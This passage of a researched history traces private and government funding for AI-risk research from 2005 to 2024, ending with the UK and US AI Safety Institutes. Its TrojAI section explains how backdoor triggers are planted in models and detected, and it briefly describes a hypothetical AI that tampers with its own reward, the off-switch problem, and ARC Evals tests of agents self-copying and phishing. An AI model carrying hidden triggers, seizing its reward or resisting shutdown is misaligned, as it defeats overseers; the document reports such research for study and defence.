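McAleese instead added up the main funders' published grants concerning risks from advanced AI, leaving out subjects such as fairness, privacy and jobs. For 2023 he found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (including Lightspeed Grants) and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, or about $80 million in total. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge a tenth of their income to charity, added perhaps $1 million, and other individuals at least as much.

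McAleese estimated company spending separately, at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He guessed the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the London start-up Conjecture, multiplied it by a typical salary, and roughly doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. He chose to double it as a compromise between the ratios in two non-profits' tax returns. Total expenses were 1.6 times the wage bill at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

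He put the cost per researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $600,000, twice Farquhar's figure. Using that number would double Farquhar's 2016 total for companies and raise the total for the whole field that year from $6.56 million to $8.2 million. Salaries had risen by 2023, so both figures may be right for their years.

Including companies, the field's funding grew from $6.56 million in 2016 to about $112 million in 2023, a seventeenfold increase, or about 50 per cent a year. The growth was certainly large, but the exact multiple means little because the 2016 figure is mostly spending and the 2023 figure is mostly awards.

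Estimates for the years between are less complete. McAleese cites an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and one by the philosopher Toby Ord that put the 2020 figure between $10 million and $50 million. For 2022, an earlier version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The FTX Future Fund's estimated $32 million brings the total to about $117 million.

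By these figures, grants fell by almost a third in 2023. Open Philanthropy awarded $27 million less than the year before and FTX funding ended, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $23 million more. The real fall may have been smaller, since some FTX recipients never got their money or had to return it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's increase is also doubtful, because its median AI grant dropped from $216,000 to $100,000 between the two versions of McAleese's post. This suggests that he had added many smaller grants, probably those from Lightspeed.

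### One dollar, several entries

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* gives the date each grant was awarded, and McAleese had to work from dates like these. By award date, Open Philanthropy's grants to Georgetown, MIRI and doctoral students fell from $60 million in 2019 to $10 million in 2020. If Georgetown's 2019 grant is spread evenly over its five years, the total instead rises from $16 million to $21 million.

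Regranting can also lead to double counting. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* lists Open Philanthropy's contribution to the 2015 competition as a $1.2 million grant to the Future of Life Institute, which then passed the money on to researchers. Adding the donors' $7.2 million to the institute's $6.7 million of awards would give $13.9 million, about twice the amount available to spend. Including the Oxford-Cambridge centre's own budget would count $1.5 million a third time.

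McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund for this reason. He does not mention removing the about $760,000 of Tallinn's money that went to the fund in 2023, but that sum is too small to matter much.

Correcting for double counting can also remove too much. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) compared a new count of all effective altruist giving with an older one. The older count had apparently excluded every grant by the charity evaluator GiveWell that had Open Philanthropy among its donors, including the other donors' money. Similarly, excluding all of the Long-Term Future Fund's AI grants in 2022 because Open Philanthropy was one of its donors would avoid about $2 million of double counting but omit about $3 million from other donors.

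McAleese's chart omits the largest gift of the period, cryptocurrency worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The gift exceeds everything else donors gave between 2005 and 2023 if it counts as AI-risk funding on the day it arrived, but its effect so far has been modest if it counts only when the institute spends it on such research. In 2025 the institute listed eight grants totalling $7.08 million, though it also runs programmes of its own. Leaving the gift out of the yearly series seems right, but the field was much richer after 2021 than the series shows.

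### Records that keep changing

Even a careful count from a grants database is only accurate for the day the data was downloaded. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the listed 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. It also reports that a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 was not in the database. A reader of Jacco's post thought that up to half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks might have been missing when the post appeared.

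Estimates also vary with how grants are classified. Good Ventures lists a $2.17 million grant to Global Shield, an advocacy group, under both AI and biosecurity, so one compiler could count all of it as AI spending and another only half.

A second count of Open Philanthropy's grants is not comparable with McAleese's. Longterm Wiki summarises an analysis that found $62.1 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, excluding tests of what AI models can do. Subtracting the 2023 figure from McAleese's $46 million would leave $2.6 million for such tests and all policy work, which is less than the grant to Epoch alone. The two analysts must have sorted the grants differently or used the database at different times.

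The largest grants are also hard to classify as AI safety funding. Open Philanthropy's awards to Georgetown and OpenAI total $132 million. McAleese put all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving at $336 million, so if he included both awards, they make up 39 per cent of it. A reader who considers the Georgetown recipient a general technology think tank and OpenAI an AI company could reasonably exclude both awards, which are more than a third of the largest funder's contribution.

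Manifund has since built a bigger database, Trace. *Announcing Trace* reports that it covers $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders, going back to 2003. The database combines grant lists with tax filings and includes estimates for donors who publish nothing. Manifund warns that an AI assigned most of the subject labels and that some may be inaccurate. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money, Trace can itemise only 9 per cent of an estimated $47 million. Trace is useful for looking up a recipient, but a yearly total taken from it would mix published grants with estimates.

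### The first nine years

Tax filings for 2005 to 2013 cover only the Singularity Institute, because the Future of Humanity Institute belonged to a British university and filed no American charity returns. A strict count of AI-risk funding could leave out the Singularity Institute's figures for 2005 and 2006, when it still officially aimed to build an AI.

A rough estimate has to rely on a few figures: the Singularity Institute's budgets of a little over $500,000 around 2010, the Oxford institute's roughly $1 million in 2013, and Farquhar's figure of $950,000 for 2014. The Oxford institute began to focus mainly on AI in late 2011, so the table gives AI a larger share of its budget from 2012.

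| | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2005–2008 | $0.8m | $2.2m | $200,000 a year, or the 2009 budget every year |
| Singularity Institute, 2009–2011 | $1.7m | $1.7m | About $550,000 a year |
| Singularity Institute, 2012–2013 | $1.1m | $1.9m | No growth, or already at the 2014 level |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2006–2011 | $0 | $1.2m | None, or a fifth, of $1 million a year |
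| Future of Humanity Institute, 2012–2013 | $1.0m | $1.6m | Half, or four-fifths, of $1 million a year |
| Total | $4.6m | $8.6m | |

This comes to between $500,000 and $1 million a year. The Oxford figures are little better than guesses, and the table leaves out the Cambridge centre, which Tallinn had only just helped to start. But the total would still be small after any plausible correction, because two small institutes did nearly all the research.

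### The series as a whole

| Year | Private money for AI-risk research | Basis | AI development, for scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2013 | $0.5m to $1m a year | Estimate from the two institutes' budgets | DeepMind raises its first £2m |
| 2014 | $1.75m | Spending, Farquhar | – |
| 2015 | $3.28m | Spending, Farquhar | OpenAI's backers pledge $1bn |
| 2016 | $6.56m | Spending, Farquhar | – |
| 2017 | $10.5m | Forecast, Farquhar | – |
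| 2018 | No estimate | – | – |
| 2019 | About $40m | 80,000 Hours, cited by McAleese | Microsoft invests $1bn in OpenAI |
| 2020 | $10m to $50m | Ord, cited by McAleese | – |
| 2021 | At least $79m | Open Philanthropy's awards to Georgetown, Berkeley and students, plus two cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI | Anthropic raises $124m |
| 2022 | $117m | Awards, McAleese's earlier version and the FTX estimate | Anthropic raises $580m |
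| 2023 | $80m, plus about $32m at companies | Awards and company estimate, McAleese | Microsoft agrees to invest $10bn in OpenAI |

The 2021 row is a partial count. Open Philanthropy gave about $60 million of that total, much of it for use in later years. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave MIRI $4 million, and an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million.

Private grants from 2005 to 2023 came to roughly $400 million, probably more than half of it from Moskovitz and Tuna. This estimate uses the funders' running totals, because adding the rows would mix spending with awards. McAleese's figures for Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund add up to about $430 million. The gifts to MIRI and the money from before Open Philanthropy's programme add perhaps $40 million. The estimate is lower than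 the sum of these because some of the money belongs to 2024 and some is counted twice.

The last column of the table lists sums that companies raised or backers promised, which the companies spent over several years, but it still gives a sense of proportion. Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI in 2023 was about 25 times everything donors had granted for AI-risk research in two decades. DeepMind's expenses were around $1 billion a year by then, so the $80 million of grants in 2023 would have covered about a month of those expenses. McAleese estimated that DeepMind spent $1.6 million to $15 million on its own safety team, at most 1.5 per cent of its budget.

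By the narrow definition, AI-risk research received very little money compared with AI development, and the gap would remain even if the private totals were off by a factor of two or three. This is good evidence that spending was low, but it doesn't show how much money the research deserved or could have used.

The estimates could also change with the definition of AI-risk research, which better records cannot settle. McAleese estimated that academic research not funded by these donors amounted to between $220,000 and $64 million a year, depending on how much related work he counted, and settled on about $1 million. At the top of his range, universities would have contributed nearly as much in 2023 as all the main grantmakers combined.

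Private giving has since grown much larger. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety in 2025 at $409 million, about as much as all donors gave from 2005 to 2023.

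## What governments paid for before 2023

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent $11.1 million in its 2017 budget year on a programme to make AI systems explain their conclusions, slightly more than Farquhar's forecast for the whole private field in 2017. His rules would have excluded the programme because it was meant to give soldiers machines they could trust, not to prevent a catastrophe. But the donors cared about the same technical problem. Karnofsky had lost faith in "tools" partly because deep neural networks were hard to inspect.

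### Public programmes on reliable AI

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016, three months after Karnofsky announced that AI would be a priority for Open Philanthropy. Research began in 2017 and ran for four years. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the test problems came from intelligence analysis, where programs classify data, and from autonomous systems, which learn through trial and reward.

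DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification*, the agency's budget book of February 2018, lists three kinds of prototype. Some teams would modify deep networks to make them easier to interpret. Others would build models around causes and structures that people could follow from the start. A third group would leave an opaque system unchanged and build a second model to explain it. DARPA also planned to test whether the explanations helped the people who received them.

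In August 2017 DARPA announced a second programme, Assured Autonomy, for driverless vehicles, drones and other machines that learn (DARPA, 2017). The usual way to approve a safety-critical machine is to test it against a standard before it enters service. *Assured Autonomy* explains that this assumes the machine will not go on learning afterwards. The programme's alternative was "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional case for safety during design and the system keeps checking and updating that case during operation.

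DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) puts spending on Explainable AI at $17.4 million in 2018 and $18.8 million in 2019, and on Assured Autonomy at $15.7 million and $17.5 million. Including the first year of Explainable AI, the two programmes cost about $81 million over three budget years. In 2019 they cost $36 million together, nearly as much as the roughly $40 million that effective altruists spent on AI safety that year.

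DARPA requested another $51.6 million for the pair in 2020, but a request is only a rough guide to spending. It had requested $22 million for Explainable AI in 2019 and received $3 million less.

Other public bodies funded similar work. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme on hidden sabotage of AI systems. The National Science Foundation wrote to researchers inviting proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy describes this invitation as part of the foundation's existing Robust Intelligence programme. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, put £33 million into trustworthy autonomous systems, and the European Union supported TAILOR, a network of laboratories.

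| Programme | Funder | Start | Budget | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | DARPA | Call in 2016, research from 2017 | $47.4m in 2017–2019 | Systems that can give reasons for their conclusions |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | 2017 | $33.2m in 2018–2019 | Safety guarantees for vehicles that learn |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Call in 2019, research from 2020 | – | Detecting hidden triggers in finished AI models |
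| Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception | DARPA | 2019 | – | Defences against inputs designed to fool AI |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | UK Research and Innovation | 2020 | £33m | Verification, security, resilience and public trust |
| TAILOR | European Union | 2020 | About €12m | Trustworthy AI that combines learning with reasoning |
| Assured neuro-symbolic AI | DARPA | 2022 | – | Trustworthy systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules |

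DARPA's calls for two later programmes show that its interest lasted. Under *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, the agency planned awards to several research teams and one more award for a separate part of the work. In the second call, issued in 2022, it presented combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning as a way to make AI "robust, assured, and, therefore, trustworthy".

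DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programmes were still minor items in public spending on AI. The US government requested $973.5 million for AI research at its non-defence agencies in 2020, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019), and an official put the Pentagon's AI investments at nearly $1 billion. DARPA's request for the two programmes was about 5 per cent of the Pentagon figure.

Even the larger totals depend on what counts as AI, as *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* found for estimates of military research spending. The report came from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded. More than two-thirds of the military science and technology money related to AI also concerned autonomy, so an analyst could count much of it as either.

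### Assured Autonomy: checking machines that learn

One of the Assured Autonomy projects went to Galois, an American company that specialises in proving software correct. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes a framework for testing and verifying vehicles and drones that rely on machine learning, partly by monitoring them while they run. The company wanted to detect or correct for unexpected changes in a machine's surroundings, and to find a way to measure how much assurance users had.

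An underwater vehicle might learn to avoid obstacles from pictures taken in clear water. The case for its safety would assume that its camera can recognise an obstacle ten metres away. In murky water that assumption fails, along with every conclusion drawn from it. A monitor could compare the incoming pictures with the training pictures, detect the difference and pass control to a slower, simpler program that engineers have already proved safe.

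This research was valuable for the systems of its day, but much of it applies only where someone can write down what safe behaviour is, such as "Stay five metres from every obstacle." The designers in the paperclip story got exactly what they specified, so a proof that their AI met its specification would not have saved anyone. There is a stronger case that the monitors matter for advanced AI, because a more capable system will also meet conditions that its training did not cover. In 2015 Dietterich won his Future of Life Institute grant to work on much the same problem.

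Public awards of this kind could be large by the private field's standards. *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, from the research institute SRI, lists $2.02 million for SRI's part in a single project. That is more than thirteen times the average research grant in the 2015 competition, and more than Farquhar's estimate for the whole field in 2014.

The comparison also shows an inconsistency in the private totals. Farquhar counted Platzer's 2015 grant for verification software, along with the rest of the competition, as spending on AI safety. If DARPA had paid Platzer for the same work under Assured Autonomy, the money would not have appeared in any private total, and probably not in any count of AI-risk research. To some extent, then, the narrow totals reflect funders' reasons for giving the money, and they are a less reliable guide to what the researchers did with it.

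The problem Assured Autonomy addressed was far from solved when the period ended. In January 2020, DARPA wrote that formal safety assurances still lagged behind the machines' other technology because machine learning was inherently unpredictable (DARPA, 2020).

### TrojAI: finding hidden triggers

IARPA's programme on Trojans is closer to the concerns of AI-risk researchers. A *Trojan* is a hidden fault that someone has deliberately trained into a model. NIST (2019), the US standards agency, gives the example of an attacker who tampers with a system that learns to read road signs. The attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained system reads ordinary signs correctly and passes its tests, but anyone can make a car that uses it run a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign.

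IARPA's *TrojAI* describes a hypothetical military program that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. A Trojan could make it classify anyone wearing a particular military patch as a civilian.

IARPA called for proposals in May 2019 and chose four lead contractors, including SRI and the chip designer Arm. The agency originally planned a two-year effort, according to its *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. Research started in 2020, and a second phase in 2022 extended it to more kinds of AI and to removing Trojans as well as finding them. The programme's page gives no budget.

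The contractors competed in rounds. Evaluators prepared models with and without Trojans, the contractors submitted programs to tell them apart, and NIST published the scores. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a trained model, without running it. The method is quick and works best on small models when the tester has similar ones for comparison. In a large model, a Trojan's traces are too faint to stand out.

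*Trigger inversion* works backwards from the fault to its cause. With the road-sign system, a tester could search for the smallest mark that makes it classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign. A clean model might need a mark that covers most of the sign, so a model that needs only a small yellow square is suspect. This method was slower but arguably did best in the competitions, especially as the models grew.

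Searching for triggers failed on language models, partly because there are so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, triggers of only three fragments. A trigger may also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which has no fixed wording to search for. Reese and colleagues call the older detection methods obsolete for such models. They also found that nobody could remove a Trojan and be certain that the model was clean.

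The question behind TrojAI, whether a model that looks safe will misbehave when conditions change, is also important for advanced AI. In 2016 Karnofsky gave the example of a machine that passes every test, then tampers with its own reward once it is capable enough. A good Trojan detector might help with this problem too. But someone deliberately plants a Trojan and chooses its trigger, whereas Karnofsky's machine would develop its behaviour from the objective its designers gave it in good faith.

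TrojAI also found faults that no attacker had planted. Models sometimes pick up false shortcuts from their data, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass, and an attacker can exploit these "natural Trojans" much like planted ones. Reese and colleagues report that some of their methods could help to find and fix such flaws. The programme spent its first years on image classifiers, small language systems and game-playing agents. It could start work on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023.

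### Public money inside the narrow field

Some public money reached people openly working on catastrophic risk. In 2015 the European Research Council, which selects proposals from every academic field, awarded Bostrom about €2 million for a project on ethical decisions about catastrophic threats. The grant was a little larger than the $1.5 million award for the Oxford-Cambridge centre that year. The project covered more than AI, so only part of the grant counts as funding for AI-risk research.

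Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley had both public and private funding. Russell already had DARPA money when Open Philanthropy was considering funding his centre. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which he wrote with three colleagues, describes a machine that tries to satisfy a person's goals without knowing at first what they are. Its acknowledgements list DARPA and the Future of Life Institute, and the National Science Foundation was paying for the lead author's doctorate.

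The same four researchers then wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, about a machine that can stop people from switching it off. If the machine is unsure what its owner wants, it can treat an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it is doing something wrong, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. The paper is clearly AI-risk research, and its acknowledgements list the National Science Foundation alongside Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

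The acknowledgements in these papers do not give amounts. Because general fellowships and career awards let researchers choose their subject, the public funders may not have known or cared that they were supporting work on catastrophic risk. But by 2016 the work was respectable enough to do on a public grant, at least for a group led by someone as senior as Russell.

### Official statements

Governments also discussed the long-term danger without spending much on it. In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. A companion plan for federal research gave the subject more weight. Its priorities for agencies included long-term safety and the alignment of AI with human values, but it provided no money for the work.

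Five years later, in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the UK government said it took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence that does not share human aims. This was an unusual statement for an official document more than a year before ChatGPT. The strategy included a commitment to assess such risks but no research programme on them.

These statements are strong evidence that officials had heard of the problem, but they also suggest that hearing about it was not enough to make them act. The White House considered the argument in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was starting its programme, and decided the matter could wait.

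### How much academic research should count

Besides programmes and grants, public money also supported universities, which employ many thousands of AI researchers. The 2020 blog post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that these researchers' incidental contribution to AI safety was at least of the same order as that of the people working on it explicitly, most of whom depended on private donors.

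The author, a doctoral student who declared his interest in the answer, started with 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI. He then estimated what share of their work might help to control a very advanced system:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

SR is the relevant share. C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and CS is the part of C that also makes present systems safer. S is the share of research devoted to the safety of present systems, and SL is the fraction of all this safety work that will also help with advanced AI. He then applied an 80 per cent discount, so an academic doing relevant work by accident counted as a fifth of someone doing it on purpose.

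The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose there are 90,000 academics, 80 per cent of AI research is on capabilities, and 5 per cent of that also improves present safety. Another 2 per cent of AI research is directly on present safety, and a tenth of all safety work carries over to advanced AI. The relevant share is then (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.006, or 540 academics. For comparison, the post cites a review that found about 110 researchers in the explicit field in 2019, which can be rounded to 100.

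| Discount | Academics, in full-value researchers | Compared with 100 explicit researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | More than five times as many |
| 50% | 270 | Nearly three times as many |
| 80% | 108 | About the same |
| 95% | 27 | About a quarter |
| 99% | 5 | About a twentieth |

The two sides are nearly equal at 80 per cent, but a reader who assumes 95 per cent will conclude that the private field did most of the useful work. The data cannot show that either figure is wrong. The result depends just as much on the carry-over fraction. If half of present safety work carries over instead of a tenth, the 108 becomes 540, and if only a hundredth does, it becomes 11.

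The author was highly confident that academia made a notable contribution but had low confidence in any particular number. He also left out industry, other academic subjects and professors' influence on students and policy, all of which would raise the academic total.

Commenters on the post mostly wanted a steeper discount. One thought that aligning AI needs focused attention and that people with other goals would seldom help with its core problems. He guessed that the explicit field did about 70 per cent of the work by value, which implies a discount of 92 per cent using the invented numbers above. He also pointed out that the post listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, then two from the explicit field in 2019 alone that seemed more significant.

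Another commenter objected that this kind of argument would make almost any cause look crowded. Thousands of biologists study animals, and some of what they learn is relevant to animal suffering, but few people would conclude that animal welfare is well funded.

Headcounts can mislead, but some of the academic work was essential. One of the nine contributions was *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine works out somebody's goals by watching what they do. Russell had helped to develop it years before his centre existed, and both his 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley papers built on it. Donors therefore had to pay him only to apply the method to a new problem, not to invent it.

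McAleese cited the post in his funding survey, but his own figure for academia was only about 1 per cent of his 2023 total, mainly because he was much stricter about what counted.

### What the "heavy constraints" were

In his 2016 case for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that interested government funders "appear to operate under heavy constraints", but did not specify them.

Judging by DARPA's own documents, the main limit on government funding for this research was subject matter rather than money. In the 2017 budget year the agency spent more on Explainable AI alone than the roughly $7.5 million that Open Philanthropy had awarded for AI by October 2016. But it chose its test problems from intelligence analysis and military vehicles, and it wanted usable tools at the end. A researcher worried about a machine that nobody would build for twenty years had to present the idea as a solution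 to one of the Pentagon's current problems. The Future of Life Institute intended its 2015 call for proposals for work that fell into this gap.

Karnofsky's essay also lists technical problems that he thought researchers could usefully start on. Public programmes soon took up several of them.

| Problem on Karnofsky's 2016 list | Public funding before 2023 |
|---|---|
| Making machine learning easier to understand | Explainable AI, from 2017 |
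| Noticing when conditions differ from those in training | Assured Autonomy, which planned monitors for this in 2020 |
| Proving that learning systems meet a specification | Assured Autonomy, from 2017 |
| Making systems robust | DARPA's robustness programme, from 2019 |
| Learning what people value | Grants and fellowships behind individual papers at Berkeley |
| Preventing a system from taking control of its own reward | None of the programmes above |

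The first four rows list adjacent research. Under the broad definition, governments did fund AI-risk research, and by 2019 DARPA alone was spending on a scale close to the donors'. Open Philanthropy suspected that publicity around the 2015 competition had encouraged Explainable AI, though it had no evidence of a connection.

Even broadly defined, safety research was still a small part of AI research. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* reports on a Georgetown study that counted work on robustness, fairness and transparency as safety research. By that count, safety research grew by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022 but made up only 2 per cent of AI research. A later update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, found an especially large rise in 2023, though its title still describes the field as small.

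The donors' description was accurate for the narrow field, which the last two rows cover. Bostrom, Russell and a few of Russell's colleagues received public money through general grants, but none of the public programmes in the first table was intended to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI.

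## From private grants to government AI safety institutes

By the end of 2023 the UK and US governments had each announced a body to test advanced AI for serious dangers. None of their earlier programmes had done this, but donors had been paying for similar work for years. Some of that work reached officials through academics who influenced what public funders asked for, and some through a programme that a donor and a public agency funded jointly. Most visibly, people from donor-funded groups went to work for governments or advised them.

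### Wording in public calls

On 28 August 2015, the National Science Foundation (NSF) issued a *Dear Colleague Letter* on self-monitoring AI systems, asking for research on machines that "recognize their own limits, accurately predict their own breakdown, and act appropriately". NSF also wanted systems to stay robust even when they modify themselves after deployment, an old concern of Yudkowsky's.

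Open Philanthropy learned that Stuart Russell had influenced some of this wording. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at NSF, had contacted him, partly because of the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference. Russell then argued for language similar to the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals. NSF's letter names Munoz-Avila as one of its two contacts, which fits this account. This is fairly good evidence that the conference, which Tallinn paid for, helped to change what a public funder wrote.

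There is much less evidence that it changed what the funder paid for. NSF told applicants that this was "neither a special competition nor a new program". Their proposals would compete with all others in the existing Robust Intelligence programme for the same budget, and NSF might return without review any that didn't fit it. The letter may have encouraged some researchers to apply, but no one seems to have counted them.

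The suspected link between the 2015 competition and DARPA's Explainable AI programme is weaker still, since no document supports it and the military had its own reasons to want such systems. However, Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell might have more influence over both agencies' funding calls than it had expected.

### A programme with two funders

On 27 February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme funded jointly with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million of that total.

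*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post announcing the programme to AI safety researchers, says that the programme took a year to negotiate and that Open Philanthropy's support was "essential". If so, the talks began around the start of 2022, well before ChatGPT was released. But "essential" comes from a thank-you to the funder and doesn't show what NSF would have done without the $5 million.

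The federal call included some of the donors' concerns. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures that developers must prevent, which fairly describes the paperclip story. It also calls for resilience to "unknown unknowns", the phrase Dietterich had used for his 2015 project, and for ways to inspect a model's internal logic.

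Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and explain how they would test its safety. NSF excluded work that made systems safer only by making them more accurate. It had $10 million available in each of two rounds, and planned up to five awards of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million per round.

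NSF ran the reviews and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had no vote, but they could observe the reviews and read the reviewers' comments with the names removed. The donors' employees could not take part in any application. In 2015, by contrast, Open Philanthropy had an adviser on the review panel. The NSF programme comes closer to what Reich wants from philanthropy because a public body judged the work, although a donor still helped to choose the subject.

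Giving up control had a drawback, as most of the 11 projects NSF announced, worth $10.9 million in total, seem only adjacent to AI-risk research. Many concern vehicles, robots or power systems. A Princeton team planned a supervisor that would watch a self-driving car or home robot and intervene when necessary. Researchers at the University of Virginia wanted to stress-test driving software with rare but realistic situations. A Harvard project on the safety of generative AI, "near and long term", is closer to AI-risk research.

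If Open Philanthropy wanted only a fifth of the $20 million of research, it got $4 million of research it wanted for its $5 million, and would have done better to fund that work directly. If it wanted half, it got $10 million of such research at half price. This calculation leaves out the value of making safety a normal subject for federal grants, which was arguably the better reason to take part.

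### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Musk signed it. Meanwhile, the British government said it would set up a taskforce on *foundation models*, large AI systems that can do many tasks.

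On 24 April 2023 the taskforce received £100 million for computing infrastructure and public service procurement. The UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, mentions ChatGPT but has little in common with the donors' arguments and does not mention catastrophe. It promises economic growth, better public services and less dependence on foreign technology, and cites research suggesting that AI could triple national productivity growth. It refers to safety often, mainly as a reason for businesses and the public to trust AI.

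By September the taskforce's purpose had changed. In late May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and a few days later all three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently warned in the *Financial Times* against a race to "God-like AI", to chair the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* quotes Sunak on the duty to "our children and our grandchildren" to develop AI safely, as well as the familiar hopes for growth.

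On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In his first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth described the taskforce's mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks from the most advanced AI. He wrote that without a neutral evaluator, companies would be "marking their own homework".

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, in London, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. The institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that scored the contestants in TrojAI.

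The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, agreed that AI "poses significant risks", and Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. In its third progress report, the institute wrote that it had begun testing advanced models for harmful capabilities before their release.

| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| UK taskforce, initial funding announced in April 2023 | £100m (about $125m) |
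| Private grants for AI-risk research in 2023 | About $80m |
| Safety spending at AI companies in 2023 | About $32m |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2024 budget year | Up to $10m |

The British sum was more than donors and companies together are estimated to have provided in 2023. However, it was start-up funding with no commitment to spend it within a year, and its original purposes went well beyond AI risk. The US institute waited until March 2024 for Congress to allow it up to $10 million, an eighth of the previous year's private grants.

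### Evaluators and advisers

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, his department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. The summit was less than five months away, so Hogarth had no time to train people and had to find those who already knew how to test large models for dangerous abilities.

ARC Evals, part of Paul Christiano's donor-funded Alignment Research Center, wanted early warning of models that could escape human control. Its first public report described a way to test whether an AI agent could acquire resources, copy itself to other machines and adapt to unfamiliar obstacles. An agent that could do all this might keep running after its developers tried to stop it.

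The researchers connected language models, including GPT-4, to tools that let them run commands and browse the web. They gave the resulting agents 12 tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files or sending a targeted phishing message. The agents completed only the easiest ones. A government can repeat such tests on each new model to see whether models are getting closer to the dangerous level, without waiting for an accident.

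The Frontier AI Taskforce announced a partnership with ARC Evals to study risks just beyond the abilities of existing models. It also arranged to work with the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and RAND, all of which had received money from Open Philanthropy. But its partners also included the commercial security firm Trail of Bits and the Collective Intelligence Project, which would help it study AI's effects on society. By the end of October it had 11 partners and had tripled the capacity of its research team, according to Hogarth (2023). ARC Evals became independent that December and took the name METR.

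The first recruits also came from a mixture of grant-funded groups and other institutions. The taskforce named five organisations where its researchers had worked. Open Philanthropy had funded three of them (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Russell's centre at Berkeley), and the other two were DeepMind and Microsoft. Christiano joined the advisory board, as did the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and two other national security officials. Yoshua Bengio, another member, was known for his work on deep learning long before he turned to catastrophic risk.

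About a year after Hogarth arrived, the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had made Jade Leung its chief technology officer. She had helped build an AI governance group at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy partly funded, before moving to OpenAI.

Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the White House's economic staff, became director of the American institute in February 2024. In April, Christiano, who had received grants from the private funders and advised them, became its head of AI safety.

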